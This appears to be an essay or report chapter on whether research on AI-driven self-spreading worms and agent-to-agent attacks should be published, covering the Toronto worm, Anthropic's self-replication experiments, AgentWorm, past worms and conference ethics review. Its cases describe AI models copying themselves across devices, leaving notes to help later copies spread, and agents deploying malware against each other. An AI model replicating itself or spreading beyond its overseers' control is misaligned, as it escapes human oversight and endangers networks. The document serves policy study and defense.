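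Jamieson O'Reilly, who founded the security firm Dvuln, was the most cautious of the three. He had no doubt that AI-driven spread was a real and growing ability. But the worm had attacked intentionally vulnerable targets, and he said that a company's monitoring and login barriers could change the outcome dramatically. He also noted that a worm carrying its own model has to move very large files around the network, which security teams could detect. He expects this advantage for defenders to shrink as models get smaller. An outsider can make such points from the published claim and results, without seeing any code.

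O'Reilly's objection agrees with the limits stated in the paper, but the University of Toronto was less careful in its announcement. It told the public that every online device was a potential target and quoted Papernot as saying that no system is immune. Neither statement is exactly false, but readers of the announcement alone wouldn't learn that the researchers had not tested the worm against ordinary defences. The announcement does mention that building such a worm takes technical expertise.

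Anthropic's report met much stronger criticism. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that Anthropic had engineered the setup to succeed. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register raised similar objections, according to the Dispute Index. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, took the report as a reminder to watch for when models acquire a dangerous ability. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considered the threat less novel than it seems.

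Kurtzer is right about much of the third experiment. The model didn't have to break a login, and it couldn't run on the machines it was spreading to. But the report discloses both limits and says that the complete replicator doesn't exist yet, so pointing this out doesn't refute its claim about what small models might do within months. A critic would have to show that small models won't improve as expected, or that the remaining steps are harder than they look.

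Some news coverage made the claim sound firmer than it was. An early ABC News story reported the end-of-year date without the condition attached to it, and didn't mention that the tests were simplified or that the researchers had removed some security steps. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) included both limits. Authors can expect journalists to repeat the first paragraph of a report more often than the section on limitations. Anthropic wrote in its first paragraph that models "may be months away" from self-replication, and in its second that the tests were simplified.

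Eight days after the report came out, Saxton responded by trying part of the idea at home. He ran a model with 1 billion parameters on the small computer that controls his lights, without connecting the model to them. It passed six of his eight checks. One of the two failures was a command to switch on a garage light that wasn't on its list of permitted devices. He concluded that something other than the model has to check the model's commands, and that the open entry point in Anthropic's test was the same kind of failure. His test involved no spreading and didn't test whether a worm could reach such a device, but it shows that a reader can draw a useful defensive lesson from a claim and a few results without building anything dangerous.

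The two teams drew different lessons about open-weight models. Anthropic, which sells access to models it keeps on its own servers, reported a danger from models that anyone can download. Papernot's team found a similar danger, but the University of Toronto quotes Papernot as saying the solutions will involve making more open-source models available. Anthropic's commercial interest gives outsiders a good reason to want to check its measurements, though it doesn't make them wrong.

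Most of this criticism was about realism. None of the specialists in Goldman's article said that the Toronto team should have kept its finding secret or released the code. Anthropic's critics mainly complained that the company had claimed too much, not that it had revealed too much. A team can't easily answer complaints about realism without making its work more dangerous. The Toronto researchers could have satisfied O'Reilly by showing that their worm evaded a company's defences, but they would have had to build the concealment they had deliberately left out.

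### The five releases compared

| Work | What the researchers tested | Main result | What they did about release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris II, March 2024 | An attack spreading between AI email assistants | The attack passed from one assistant to another in a test setting | Told Google and OpenAI; made the code public |
| Fudan University, December 2024 and March 2025 | Models making running copies of themselves | Two models succeeded in 5 and 9 of 10 trials; later, 11 of 32 systems succeeded | Published success rates for named models as a warning to governments |
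| *AgentWorm* (first called *ClawWorm*), March 2026 | An attack spreading between AI agents | The attack passed between agents on a controlled testbed | Published the claim, measurements and a survey of operators' settings |
| Toronto worm, Guan and colleagues, June 2026 | An AI-driven worm on 33 simulated machines | Copies on 61.8 per cent of machines on average, over 15 runs | Consulted the university and told Canadian government bodies; published results, advice and an outline of the method; kept back the code and key details; promised the test network and vetted access |
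| Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman, October 2026 | Separate steps towards a worm on household devices | One open-weight model reached all 8 imitation devices in 4 of 5 trials | Published the claim, results, limits and general advice before a complete worm existed |

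## Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

The Morris II team made its code public, while the Toronto team kept its code private. Either decision could have been right, depending on whether attackers or defenders had more to gain from the code. AI governance researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe describe the factors that determine this in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019). Publishing research can make misuse easier, but it can also help people protect themselves, and the balance varies from one field to another.

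### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

In their framework, whether publishing a finding helps attackers or defenders more depends on three factors. The first is who can use the finding. Attackers gain only if they understand it and have the skill and equipment to act on it, and the same is true of defenders. The second is how fast anyone can make a fix and distribute it. Publication may bring more people to work on the problem, but this helps only if a solution exists and reaches those at risk. The third is whether attackers would have discovered the finding anyway. If so, publishing gives them little, while defenders may have had no other way to learn of the danger.

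Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that AI researchers had taken most of their ideas on this subject from the long argument over publishing software flaws. Publishing a flaw often helps defenders, since a vendor can write one patch and offer it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI research might not work the same way, and advised AI researchers to look at other fields as well.

Whether publication lowers the expected damage depends on how much it raises the chance of an attack and how much damage it helps defenders avoid. Let q be the chance that somebody carries out the attack if the details stay private, p the chance if they are published, and d the share of the damage that defenders avoid because of the publication. Publishing lowers the expected damage if p(1 − d) < q, which means d > 1 − q/p. If publication raises the chance of an attack from 80 to 100 per cent, defenders need to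 avoid more than a fifth of the damage for the expected damage to fall. If it raises the chance from 10 to 40 per cent, they need to avoid more than three-quarters. Nobody knows these numbers for a real paper, but two people who agree about how much a paper helps defenders can still disagree about publishing it because they differ on what attackers would have done without it.

### Who can use the knowledge

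Anyone who wanted to misuse the H5N1 papers needed a laboratory, biological materials and trained staff, and few readers had all three. But people can copy code for free and run it without understanding it. Happe and colleagues argue that the expense of setting up a biological laboratory limits abuse, whereas an off-the-shelf language model costs very little to start using and almost nothing to pass on. This difference is the clearest reason to be more cautious about publishing AI attacks than pathogen research.

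Publication saves attackers less work when a worm has to carry its own model, because defenders may notice the large files, as O'Reilly pointed out. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said today's large models take up hundreds of gigabytes. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the largest models have to run in data centres, where their developers can shut them down. Smaller open-weight models weaken this protection. An agent-to-agent attack doesn't need to move large files, because its victims already have models and it only has to copy some text.

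Defenders also benefit from code being easy to copy. A security team can try a published exploit on its own systems the same day, and thousands of teams can do so at once. By contrast, as Osterholm had argued, countries short of resources could do little with the genetic details in Fouchier's paper. The ease of using published code is a reason to worry about attackers, but it also means that a larger share of defenders can use it.

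### How fast a fix can be made and spread

Defenders usually respond faster in computing than in biology. A flu vaccine takes months to produce, and health workers then have to give it to people, while an engineer can sometimes write a patch in days. Installing patches takes longer, and GovAI cites data from 2008 to 2014 suggesting that half of users took about 100 days. During attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021, owners patched 80 per cent of servers within 10 days and more than 92 per cent within 23. GovAI suspects that this was unusually quick because attackers were already breaking in, and estimates that 90 per cent of users of popular software now install a patch within two weeks to three months. This estimate may be optimistic for large organisations and household devices.

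The ability to patch software, even slowly, is a reason for less caution than in biology, provided that patching stops the attack. It stopped older worms such as WannaCry, which relied on particular flaws and could not spread through machines without them. Guan and colleagues contrast this with their own worm, which works out a separate strategy for each target. If one flaw is patched, it can look for another. General maintenance still helps, since the Toronto worm relied mostly on known flaws and weak passwords, but it is far more work for a network's owner than installing one urgent update.

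A worm may also improve after its release. In Anthropic's October experiments, small models left notes for later copies of themselves. Nolan reports that the models' success rate at one setup task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. This task is only one step in spreading, but the result suggests defenders shouldn't assume a released worm will stay as weak as the one in the paper.

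Some weaknesses in language models have no patch, because retraining may not remove them completely. This makes an agent-to-agent attack more like a pathogen than an ordinary software flaw, which is a reason to be more cautious about publishing the text that carries it. But an agent's operator can often limit what the agent is allowed to do, even if its model can still be tricked by an attack. Operators can act the same day on advice to switch on the controls that *AgentWorm* found unused, so there is little reason to delay publishing it.

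Publication can also prompt people to work on defences that don't exist yet. David Lie made this argument about the Toronto worm in Scientific American, calling it a "wake-up call" and saying that the demonstration gives researchers a reason to develop countermeasures sooner. A claim supported by credible results may be enough to motivate this work.

### Whether attackers would have found it anyway

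Fouchier's and Kawaoka's groups reached similar results separately, and neither used novel methods. Other leading flu laboratories could probably have gotten the same results without the papers. That doesn't mean a terrorist group could have, and the board's minority was worried about readers less skilled than the authors.

Rediscovery may be quicker in software than in biology, because an experiment needs only a computer and can fail many times in an afternoon without hurting anyone. AI shortens the search further. Papernot also believed that others were already building worms like his in private. If so, withholding the details protects people for less time than it would in biology, which is a reason for less caution.

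However, it matters who finds the attack. A government agency may keep a powerful exploit secret for years because it has other uses for it, while a criminal or a bored teenager might release it immediately. A team that defends publication by saying that others already have the attack also needs to show that those others would release it. Otherwise, publication may still greatly increase the chance of an attack.

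H5N1 might have evolved to spread between people without anyone's help, so the papers might have been useful even if nobody meant harm. AI worms have no close equivalent to this natural risk. Anthropic's agents did once deploy self-replicating malware against one another without an attacker, but only in an experiment that gave them conflicting goals. The case for publishing a worm paper therefore has to rest almost entirely on its value against people who mean harm, which is another reason for more caution.

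Most computer worms, however, do much less harm than a pandemic. GovAI estimates that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worse versions could plausibly have caused around $100 billion. An attack on hospitals could kill people, but owners can rebuild computers. The NSABB feared a pandemic deadlier than the 1918 flu. This difference is a strong reason not to copy biosecurity rules wholesale, though it doesn't help decide whether a given worm paper should include code.

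### The Slammer worm of 2003

SQL Slammer, the best-known worm built from a researcher's published code, appeared after the researcher had followed standard disclosure practice. In *The Inside Story of SQL Slammer*, British security researcher David Litchfield describes how he found flaws in SQL Server, Microsoft's database software, in May 2002 and reported them to the company. Microsoft released a patch that July and agreed to let him speak about the flaws at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. He demonstrated working code there and warned that the flaws could lead to the next big worm if people didn't install the patch.

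The Slammer worm, which appeared on 25 January 2003, was written by someone unknown who used Litchfield's demonstration code as a template. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable ones within 10 minutes, too quickly for people to respond. It carried no destructive program, but its traffic caused flight cancellations, stopped cash machines and took down the emergency telephone system in Washington state.

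Litchfield almost immediately had doubts about publishing exploit code. On 29 January the Washington Post quoted him as saying "I will probably no longer publish such code". Smith (2003) shared the article with Bugtraq, a mailing list for security researchers, in *David Litchfield talks about the SQL Worm in the Washington Post*. Litchfield then asked the list whether publishing exploit code did more harm than good. He received more than 100 replies, all asking him to continue, and told eWeek (*Slammer Worm Raises Bigger Security Questions*) that he would probably decide case by case and publish after a grace period. *NGS Researchers to Continue Sharing Code* (Fisher, 2003) reports that he had resumed his old policy by 5 February. In 2010 he still remembered Slammer as the moment when "a fun, intellectual pursuit suddenly had real consequences".

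He told Leyden (2003), in *Slammer*, that he thought his code had saved the worm's author about 20 minutes, because whoever wrote Slammer was skilled enough to manage without it. He said thousands of people could work out a flaw from its patch alone. He also argued that publishing the details let security companies update their products and showed developers why a mistake was dangerous. Seven people had written to say that they had used demonstration code to get a bigger security budget.

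If Litchfield's code saved the worm's author only 20 minutes, as he estimated, it barely changed the chance of an attack. But he was judging his own work, and he couldn't know whether the author would have chosen this flaw without a template. The replies he received are also weak evidence, since people read Bugtraq largely because they wanted this kind of information.

The evidence that Litchfield's code helped defenders isn't strong either. He guessed that nine in ten SQL servers were still unpatched when Slammer struck, six months after the patch and his warning, and that only one in ten were unpatched afterwards. He based both figures on his experience of testing clients' systems, so they are rough, but they suggest that most administrators ignored the demonstration and patched in response to the worm. Anyone who argues for publishing code because it makes people patch should explain why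 they would do so this time.

### Mirai, WannaCry and Shai-Hulud

Mirai shows what can happen when the code for a working worm, rather than for exploiting a single flaw, becomes public. It infected internet-connected cameras, routers and similar devices and used them to flood websites with traffic. On 30 September 2016, after some of the largest attacks of this kind then on record, its author posted the source code on a hacking forum. On 21 October, a Mirai attack on Dyn, a company that helps direct internet traffic, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites difficult to reach. In late November, a variant disrupted service for about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) found that infections peaked at about 600,000 devices in late November, and that rival operators were by then running their own versions.

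Mirai was already causing serious damage before its code was published, so publication can't explain everything that followed. But it gave a proven tool to people who hadn't built one, and new variants kept appearing for years, long after the original authors had pleaded guilty.

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked powerful exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, which had the same effect as publishing them. GovAI notes that attackers used them in both WannaCry and NotPetya within two months, and calls this an unusual natural experiment. Nobody had turned the exploits into a worm while the NSA held them. Microsoft had released a patch the month before the leak, but many users hadn't installed it. An accidental kill switch in WannaCry halted the attack after seven hours.

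In May 2026 the criminal hacking group TeamPCP posted the source code of the Shai-Hulud worm online to recruit imitators. The worm, which first appeared in September 2025, spreads through npm, a public library of code that programmers add to their own software. SecurityWeek's *TeamPCP Ups the Game, Releases Shai-Hulud Worm’s Source Code* reports that the group included detailed instructions and promised money to people who used the worm. GitHub, which hosted the code, removed it, but copies had already appeared elsewhere. The first modified versions were attacking programmers within days, according to SecurityWeek's *First Shai-Hulud Worm Clones Emerge* and Paganini (2026), in *Shai-Hulud worm copycats emerge after source code leak*.

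By June the worm's fourth generation had affected more than 170 npm packages with a very large number of weekly downloads. *Mini Shai-Hulud worm turns public, NCC Group warns* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the security company NCC Group still attributed that campaign to TeamPCP itself, so the figure doesn't measure what the imitators did. NCC Group also warned that attacks were becoming harder to attribute as the code spread.

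These releases are a poor guide to the effects of publishing an academic paper. Mirai and Shai-Hulud had already worked against real targets, and TeamPCP was paying people to attack. A laboratory prototype would need more work before attackers could use it, and it would come without a reward. But the cases suggest that defenders have little time once complete code is public, and that taking down the original doesn't remove the copies others have made.

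Famous worms are also a biased sample, because people remember the exploit that somebody turned into Slammer but not the many published exploits that nobody used. Estimating the effect of publication requires comparing the famous cases with the unused exploits.

### Measurements of what disclosure does

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, used records of attempted attacks on many organisations to compare flaws made public through full disclosure with flaws disclosed through channels that at first limited who saw the details. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws started sooner, spread faster and reached a larger share of the possible targets. The total volume of attacks did not differ.

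For an ordinary exploit, that is a mixed result, because attacks came earlier but did not increase. For a worm, timing may matter more than volume, since more machines are still unpatched when an attack comes earlier, and each infected machine helps to infect others. The study was observational, so the two groups of flaws may have differed in ways that its analysis could not fully account for.

In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) counted attacks on decoy computers. When a vendor patched a secret flaw, attacks on it spiked and then gradually declined. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks. The spike fits Litchfield's point that a patch reveals the flaw even if nobody publishes an exploit, so some of the harm people blame on exploit code might have happened without it.

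Neither study separates the effect of publishing working code from that of publishing a technical description, and both used data from before AI could turn a description into working code. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that detailed disclosure leads to earlier attacks. It doesn't show that publication leaves people worse off overall, because neither study could measure the attacks prevented when publication prompted vendors to act faster or helped developers avoid others' mistakes.

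Those benefits may take years to appear. From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or even millions of systems. GovAI attributes the later decline in these worms to better security, which companies introduced after repeated attacks. Published research probably helped improve security too, but it's hard to separate its effect from that of the attacks.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

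If AI improves attackers' ability to use a published finding more than defenders' ability to fix the problem, older evidence will understate the risk. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026), the most direct test so far, had mixed results. It tested seven AI systems on exploiting and repairing the same flaws in five software environments. The flaws had no public solutions, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. In two of those three, no system earned any points for repair.

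Heldt and colleagues also tested three systems on 209 publicly known flaws. GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, and Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. GPT-5.3-Codex repaired 175 and exploited 161, though the difference could be due to chance. It repaired almost as many flaws as GPT-5.5 but exploited 40 fewer, so its apparent lean towards defence came from being worse at attack.

The two scores aren't measured on quite the same scale, because a repair has to stop the attack and keep the program working, while an exploit only has to succeed. But attackers and defenders face this imbalance in real life too. Repairs could also fail later. Another exploit still worked in 92 (about 18 per cent) of the 524 test intervals in which a defender had blocked the original one.

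In the study, telling the AI systems where in the program to look raised their repair scores in three of the five environments and made no difference in the other two. Specific information can therefore help a defender's AI write a fix. This supports giving vendors full details, but it does little to support giving them to everyone, because most readers can't repair the software.

AI can help both sides find flaws, help attackers write exploits and help vendors write patches, but it does much less to get patches installed. GovAI therefore expects a more capable model to increase the risk from worms for the first two weeks to three months after its release. It thinks defenders may gain after six to 12 months, as companies replace old software with new versions that AI has checked. A paper that describes a new attack method could produce a similar pattern, with most of the danger in the weeks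 after publication.

That danger could be large. GovAI asked experts and forecasters to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write an elite exploit with three months' work. The median expert gave a 41 per cent chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026, about 3.5 times the estimate without that ability. Forecasters with strong track records gave 15 per cent, three times their starting estimate. Only 17 to 21 people took part in each round, and the two groups' answers differed widely, so the figures are better evidence that the risk would rise than of how much it would rise.

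Happe and colleagues similarly think that AI agents favour attackers in the short term because they lower the skill and money an attack requires, but that in the long run the same tools could give more people access to security testing. They also found that attackers mostly use language models to speed up familiar work, and rarely for new kinds of attack. An attacker following a published method doesn't need to invent a new kind of attack, so each year more of the less skilled readers may be able to turn a description into code.

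### Real attacks based on published AI worms

No widely reported attack appears to be based on Morris II, *AgentWorm*, the Toronto worm or Anthropic's experiments. This is mildly reassuring about Morris II, whose code has been public since March 2024. It is much less reassuring about the others, because the Toronto team withheld its code, Anthropic's worm had spread only across simulated devices that required no login, and all three publications date from 2026. Attacks can come months after publication, as Slammer did six months after Litchfield's talk.

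An attack based on one of these papers might also be hard to trace to it. Investigators could link Slammer to Litchfield because the worm's author had reused Litchfield's code. Someone who borrowed only the idea of an agent-to-agent attack could write new text that contained no sign of the paper.

Attackers have used other public AI tools. Happe and colleagues report that somebody used an open-source program for running AI agents to break into Thailand's Ministry of Finance. They also describe the July 2026 JadePuffer attack as the first documented ransomware operation carried out entirely by a language model, but they don't describe either attack as a worm.

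## Review by universities and security conferences

At present, authors mostly judge for themselves, before publishing a paper on a self-spreading attack, whether it would help attackers more than defenders. A university ethics board may review the plan for an experiment, but universities set up these boards to protect research participants. A conference committee may review the finished paper, but its main purpose is to choose good papers. Authors can also post a paper online before either group has seen it.

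### What ethics boards cover

In the United States, a regulation called the Common Rule requires ethics boards to review federally funded research on human subjects. A human subject is a living person whom researchers interact with or intervene on to get data, or whose identifiable private information they obtain. An experiment in which AI agents attack one another on a closed network has no human subjects, so the researchers may never have to consult an ethics board, even if their result could later help someone harm thousands of people.

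In *The Menlo Report*, Kenneally and Dittrich (2012) proposed asking whether research could harm anyone, including people who don't take part in it. They also pointed out that "intervention" in the existing definition of human-subjects research includes manipulating a person's surroundings. This might cover the devices in their home, so a worm test on real household devices could need approval when the same test on simulated devices would not.

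They also warned that boards with little technical knowledge might wrongly exempt risky projects from full review. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues report the same complaint in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, from security researchers they interviewed in 2025 and early 2026. Many countries have no such boards. The Toronto team had to consult several university offices because no existing process fitted its worm.

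### The Menlo Report's four principles

Kenneally and Dittrich were the lead authors for a working group, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, that adapted medical research ethics to computing. The group took three principles from the 1979 Belmont Report, a foundation of American research ethics, and added the last one below.

- Respect for persons: people choose freely whether to take part, and researchers also consider people whom the work affects without being its target.
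- Beneficence: researchers avoid doing harm, and systematically weigh probable harms against probable benefits.
- Justice: the burdens and benefits of research fall fairly on different people.
- Respect for law and public interest: researchers check the law, are open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do.

These principles can conflict when a team demonstrates a worm, because openness about methods favours a full description, while avoiding harm may favour leaving parts out. Kenneally and Dittrich don't rank the principles, but they tell researchers to consider how malicious actors might use the results. They also apply the principle of justice to the publication of software flaws, since attackers may benefit from the information before anyone can fix the flaw, while developers bear the burden.

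One of their examples works less well for a new worm. A researcher who runs live malware in a laboratory might accidentally infect other computers, and they suggest that a board weigh this risk against the infections users already face every day. That is reasonable for malware already in circulation, since an accident would add little to the problem. But users don't yet face infections from a new kind of worm, so an accident could start a new outbreak.

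The working group did not recommend any way of enforcing its principles. Security conferences eventually did some of that.

### How conferences check ethics

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, where committees review papers, as journals do in other fields. The four leading security conferences are USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, ACM CCS and NDSS. Hantke and colleagues read 99 of their calls for papers and interviewed 20 researchers, including several former chairs. USENIX Security first mentioned ethics in its call in 2013, and all four conferences had done so by 2017.

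The conferences became stricter after 2021, when IEEE S&P accepted a paper by University of Minnesota researchers who had deliberately submitted vulnerable code to the Linux kernel without asking its developers. The following year, IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees, and NDSS now has one as well. At CCS, the chairs of the subject tracks handle ethics review.

An ethics committee normally sees a paper only if an ordinary reviewer flags it. One or two members then read the paper, question the authors and make a recommendation. The programme chairs decide whether to accept the paper, and have sometimes published a paper with a statement about its ethics attached. Like the NSABB in 2011, the committee can only advise, and it sees the work after the experiment. The chairs can refuse to publish the paper, a power the NSABB did not have.

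A paper with ethical problems can be accepted if its reviewers assess only the technical work. A rejected paper can also be submitted elsewhere, and one interviewee had seen one of the four conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. Senior researchers recalled that a service offering authors ethics advice closed because few people used it, which suggests that researchers may not seek early review voluntarily. The interviewees may also have cared more about ethics than most of their colleagues do.

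### The rules for 2026

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) compares six conferences, and its updated version covers the 2026 rules. In the table, "conditional" means a rule applies only to some papers or is only encouraged.

| Rule | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | IEEE EuroS&P | ACM CCS | NDSS | ACM AsiaCCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | Required | Required | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |
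| Stakeholder analysis | Required | – | – | Conditional | – | – |
| Benefits and harms | Required | Conditional | Required | Conditional | Required | – |
| Mitigations | Required | Conditional | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |
| Possible misuse | Conditional | – | – | Conditional | – | – |
| Ethics-board review | Conditional | Conditional | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |
| Disclosure of flaws | Conditional | Conditional | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |
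| Right to reject a paper over ethics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All six conferences can reject a paper whose authors handle ethics badly, but none requires every author to discuss misuse. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS give authors only a sentence or two of guidance. CCS refers its authors to the USENIX rules for details.

### A paper under the USENIX rules

Under USENIX's 2026 rules, a paper showing that an attack can spread between AI agents from different companies on a closed test network would need an appendix of up to one page called "Ethical Considerations". The chairs can reject the paper without review if the appendix is missing or inadequate, and approval from a university ethics board does not replace it.

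The team first lists the stakeholders, everyone the experiment or its publication might affect. Here they would include the companies that make the models and agents, the operators who run them, the people whose messages the agents handle, and the researchers themselves. The Toronto team followed this format but didn't list network operators separately.

The team then describes the harms and benefits for each group, treating the experiment separately from its publication. The main danger is that the attack escapes during the experiment or that someone copies it after publication. Operators benefit from publication if they learn which settings to change. USENIX also asks about future effects, so the team should consider whether better AI tools could soon turn a partial description into a working attack.

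The team must then describe its mitigations, which might include isolating its network, warning the companies and leaving out the text that carries the attack. It must also state which harms remain, such as the risk to operators who never hear the warning.

Finally, the team explains why it did the research and why it wants to publish it. USENIX warns authors not to choose an answer and then look for an argument to support it, and accepts that the right choice is sometimes not to publish finished work. For a self-spreading attack, these two explanations are the most useful part of the analysis, because a reason that justifies doing an experiment may not justify publishing all of it.

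The conference also expects researchers to report a flaw to those responsible as soon as they find it, and may reject a paper if they haven't done so before submission and can't justify the delay. When a flaw affects many organisations, the conference suggests using a coordinator such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

The rule on sharing code favours release. Authors must normally give reviewers the code and data needed to evaluate a paper, and keep them publicly available after acceptance. USENIX allows exceptions, including to prevent misuse of an attack before defences are in place, but authors must explain why they need one. A team therefore has to justify withholding a worm under this rule, but not releasing it. The ethics appendix should make teams justify release too, but one page leaves little room to do it well.

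Many authors dislike having to write an ethics section. In 2025, when USENIX Security first required one, it rejected more than 20 per cent of submissions in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. Over half the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed said that writing such sections helped them think about their work, but two junior researchers admitted to copying text from other papers or having a language model write it. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) suggests that authors often neglect ethics because they don't realise their work raises ethical questions. The requirement is still worth having because those authors wouldn't discuss ethics without it.

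### Preprints

USENIX lets authors post a preprint, give talks and announce flaws while its reviewers are still reading the paper, so a rejection may not keep the work from attackers. Two of Hantke's interviewees weren't worried about rejected papers appearing elsewhere, because such papers do little for an academic's career, but attackers can use a paper wherever it is published.

The preprint server arXiv is the main place where computer scientists share papers before peer review. Volunteers moderate submissions, and each author can normally submit two new papers a month. In 2026 arXiv announced a one-year suspension for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model. The evidence must be "incontrovertible", such as references to papers that don't exist, according to CERN Courier (2026). A section chair must confirm each suspension, and authors can appeal, according to The Next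 Web.

These measures deal with careless papers and their number. They don't require anyone to assess whether a careful, accurate paper would help an attacker. Authors also can't easily have a paper removed once arXiv has announced it, because arXiv treats it as part of the permanent record and considers removal requests only if the submitter had no legal right to license the work.

### An audit of 54 papers

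Happe and Cito studied how researchers report on ethics when they build autonomous hacking agents, which use language models to choose and carry out attacks on computer systems. In June 2026 they searched Scopus, an index of academic publications, and kept 35 of the 215 papers they found. They added 19 more, all preprints, from 186 papers that cited two early works in the field. To qualify, a paper had to present a working agent as its main contribution and report the results of running it. Happe and Cito left out benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, and programs that only write exploits.

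Happe and Cito scored each paper on 11 questions drawn from the Menlo Report and the conference rules, with one added about future models. For most questions, a paper could address the issue fully, partly or not at all. Happe did the coding and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then coded the papers separately, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

Happe and Cito found that 57 per cent of the papers acknowledged that someone could misuse the agent, but only 15 per cent reported a concrete mitigation. The mitigations they counted as concrete were reporting a flaw or a bypassed safeguard to the company responsible, restricting access to the agent for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to language models. By contrast, 91 per cent described how the researchers had protected their own laboratory or the immediate target.

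Researchers released their code for 39 per cent of the papers. For another 11 per cent, they withheld the full code but published the instructions they had given the model to make it attack. In only 7 per cent did they say they had withheld the code or restricted access to it for security reasons, and in the remaining 43 per cent they didn't say whether the code was available. In 17 per cent of the papers, researchers got around a model's safeguards, and none of them reported telling the model's maker.

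Authors who released code or instructions were more likely to mention misuse (70 per cent) than those who didn't (44 per cent), so acknowledging a danger evidently doesn't stop people from publishing. Some may have considered the danger and decided that openness was better for defenders, but few explained such a decision. Authors explicitly weighed the harms against the benefits and stated a decision in only 7 per cent of all the papers.

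The gap between 57 and 15 per cent depends partly on the definition of "concrete". General advice to harden a system didn't count, although it may be the best advice available against an agent that uses well-known attacks. Counting it raises the share of papers with a countermeasure to 33 per cent. Happe and Cito also tried a much more generous reading, in which every unreleased program counted as a deliberate precaution and every protected laboratory as recognition of misuse. Even then, 96 per cent of papers counted as recognising the danger and 70 per cent as acting on it.

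The audit measures what researchers reported, which may differ from what they did. It gives no credit to a team that warned a company or kept its code private for safety without reporting it. The sample is small, most of the papers came out before the 2026 rules, and Happe and Cito wrote one of the two early works they used to find papers. The audit also doesn't single out self-spreading attacks, so its percentages don't show how researchers who build worms behave. Those researchers may be more careful, as the Toronto team was.

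Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will close the gap, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing stakeholders and possible harms. They want conferences to ask authors directly what they released and how defenders can protect themselves. That seems an easy improvement, since reviewers could check both answers in a few minutes.

### The unilateralist's curse

Leaving the decision to each team leads to too much dangerous publication, even if every team thinks carefully. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why. Suppose several groups could each publish the same dangerous result, and all of them want to do what is best for the public. Some will overestimate the benefits and others underestimate them. If any group can publish alone, the most optimistic one determines the outcome, and the more groups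 there are, the more likely it is that one of them badly overestimates the benefits.

If each of N groups has an independent chance p of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does so and makes the result public is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten groups and a 10 per cent chance each, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. If common standards cut each group's chance of error to 3 per cent, that chance would fall to about 26 per cent.

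Real groups read the same papers and may make the same mistakes, so their judgments aren't independent, and the chance that at least one publishes would usually be lower than 65 per cent. It would still be higher than any one group's chance, unless they all thought exactly alike.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They might discuss the decision with the others, or accept the group's decision even if they disagree. A team can also ask, without contacting the others, whether it would still want to publish if every other team with the same result had decided against it. The last approach suits worm researchers best because they may not know who else has the result, and sharing it to find out could spread the danger.

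The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one party can block useful research. If useful papers needed separate approval from a university, a funder, a conference and a government, and each wrongly refused 10 per cent of them, about 34 per cent would never be published. This is a good reason to have one competent review instead of several bodies that can each veto a paper.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Computer security partly supports this objection, because a rule of waiting for general agreement might have protected slow vendors from full disclosure. But full disclosure has mostly involved flaws that a vendor could patch. When nobody can repair the damage quickly, one team's mistake does more harm, and the case for consulting others is stronger.

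### Proposals for a review body

Happe and colleagues suggest that institutions create dedicated boards to review new AI hacking systems before publication and judge whether they would spread dangerous abilities. They take the idea from biosecurity, and think the most dangerous systems may need graded precautions like those of biological laboratories. For example, researchers would test a system that could sabotage critical infrastructure only in isolation, and would not publish it openly.

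They also want conferences to require a structured misuse assessment in every relevant paper. Authors would compare the benefit to attackers and defenders, describe the safeguards, and say whether they could undo the release and how easily others could use the system. They would also have to consider what happens if somebody modifies the software or connects it to a better model. These questions fit self-spreading attacks better than the general USENIX format does, especially the one about undoing a release, because a worm's release can almost never be undone.

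They argue in part that coordinated disclosure doesn't work well for an agent that chooses its own targets, because there is no particular vendor to notify. Review before publication would fill some of that gap.

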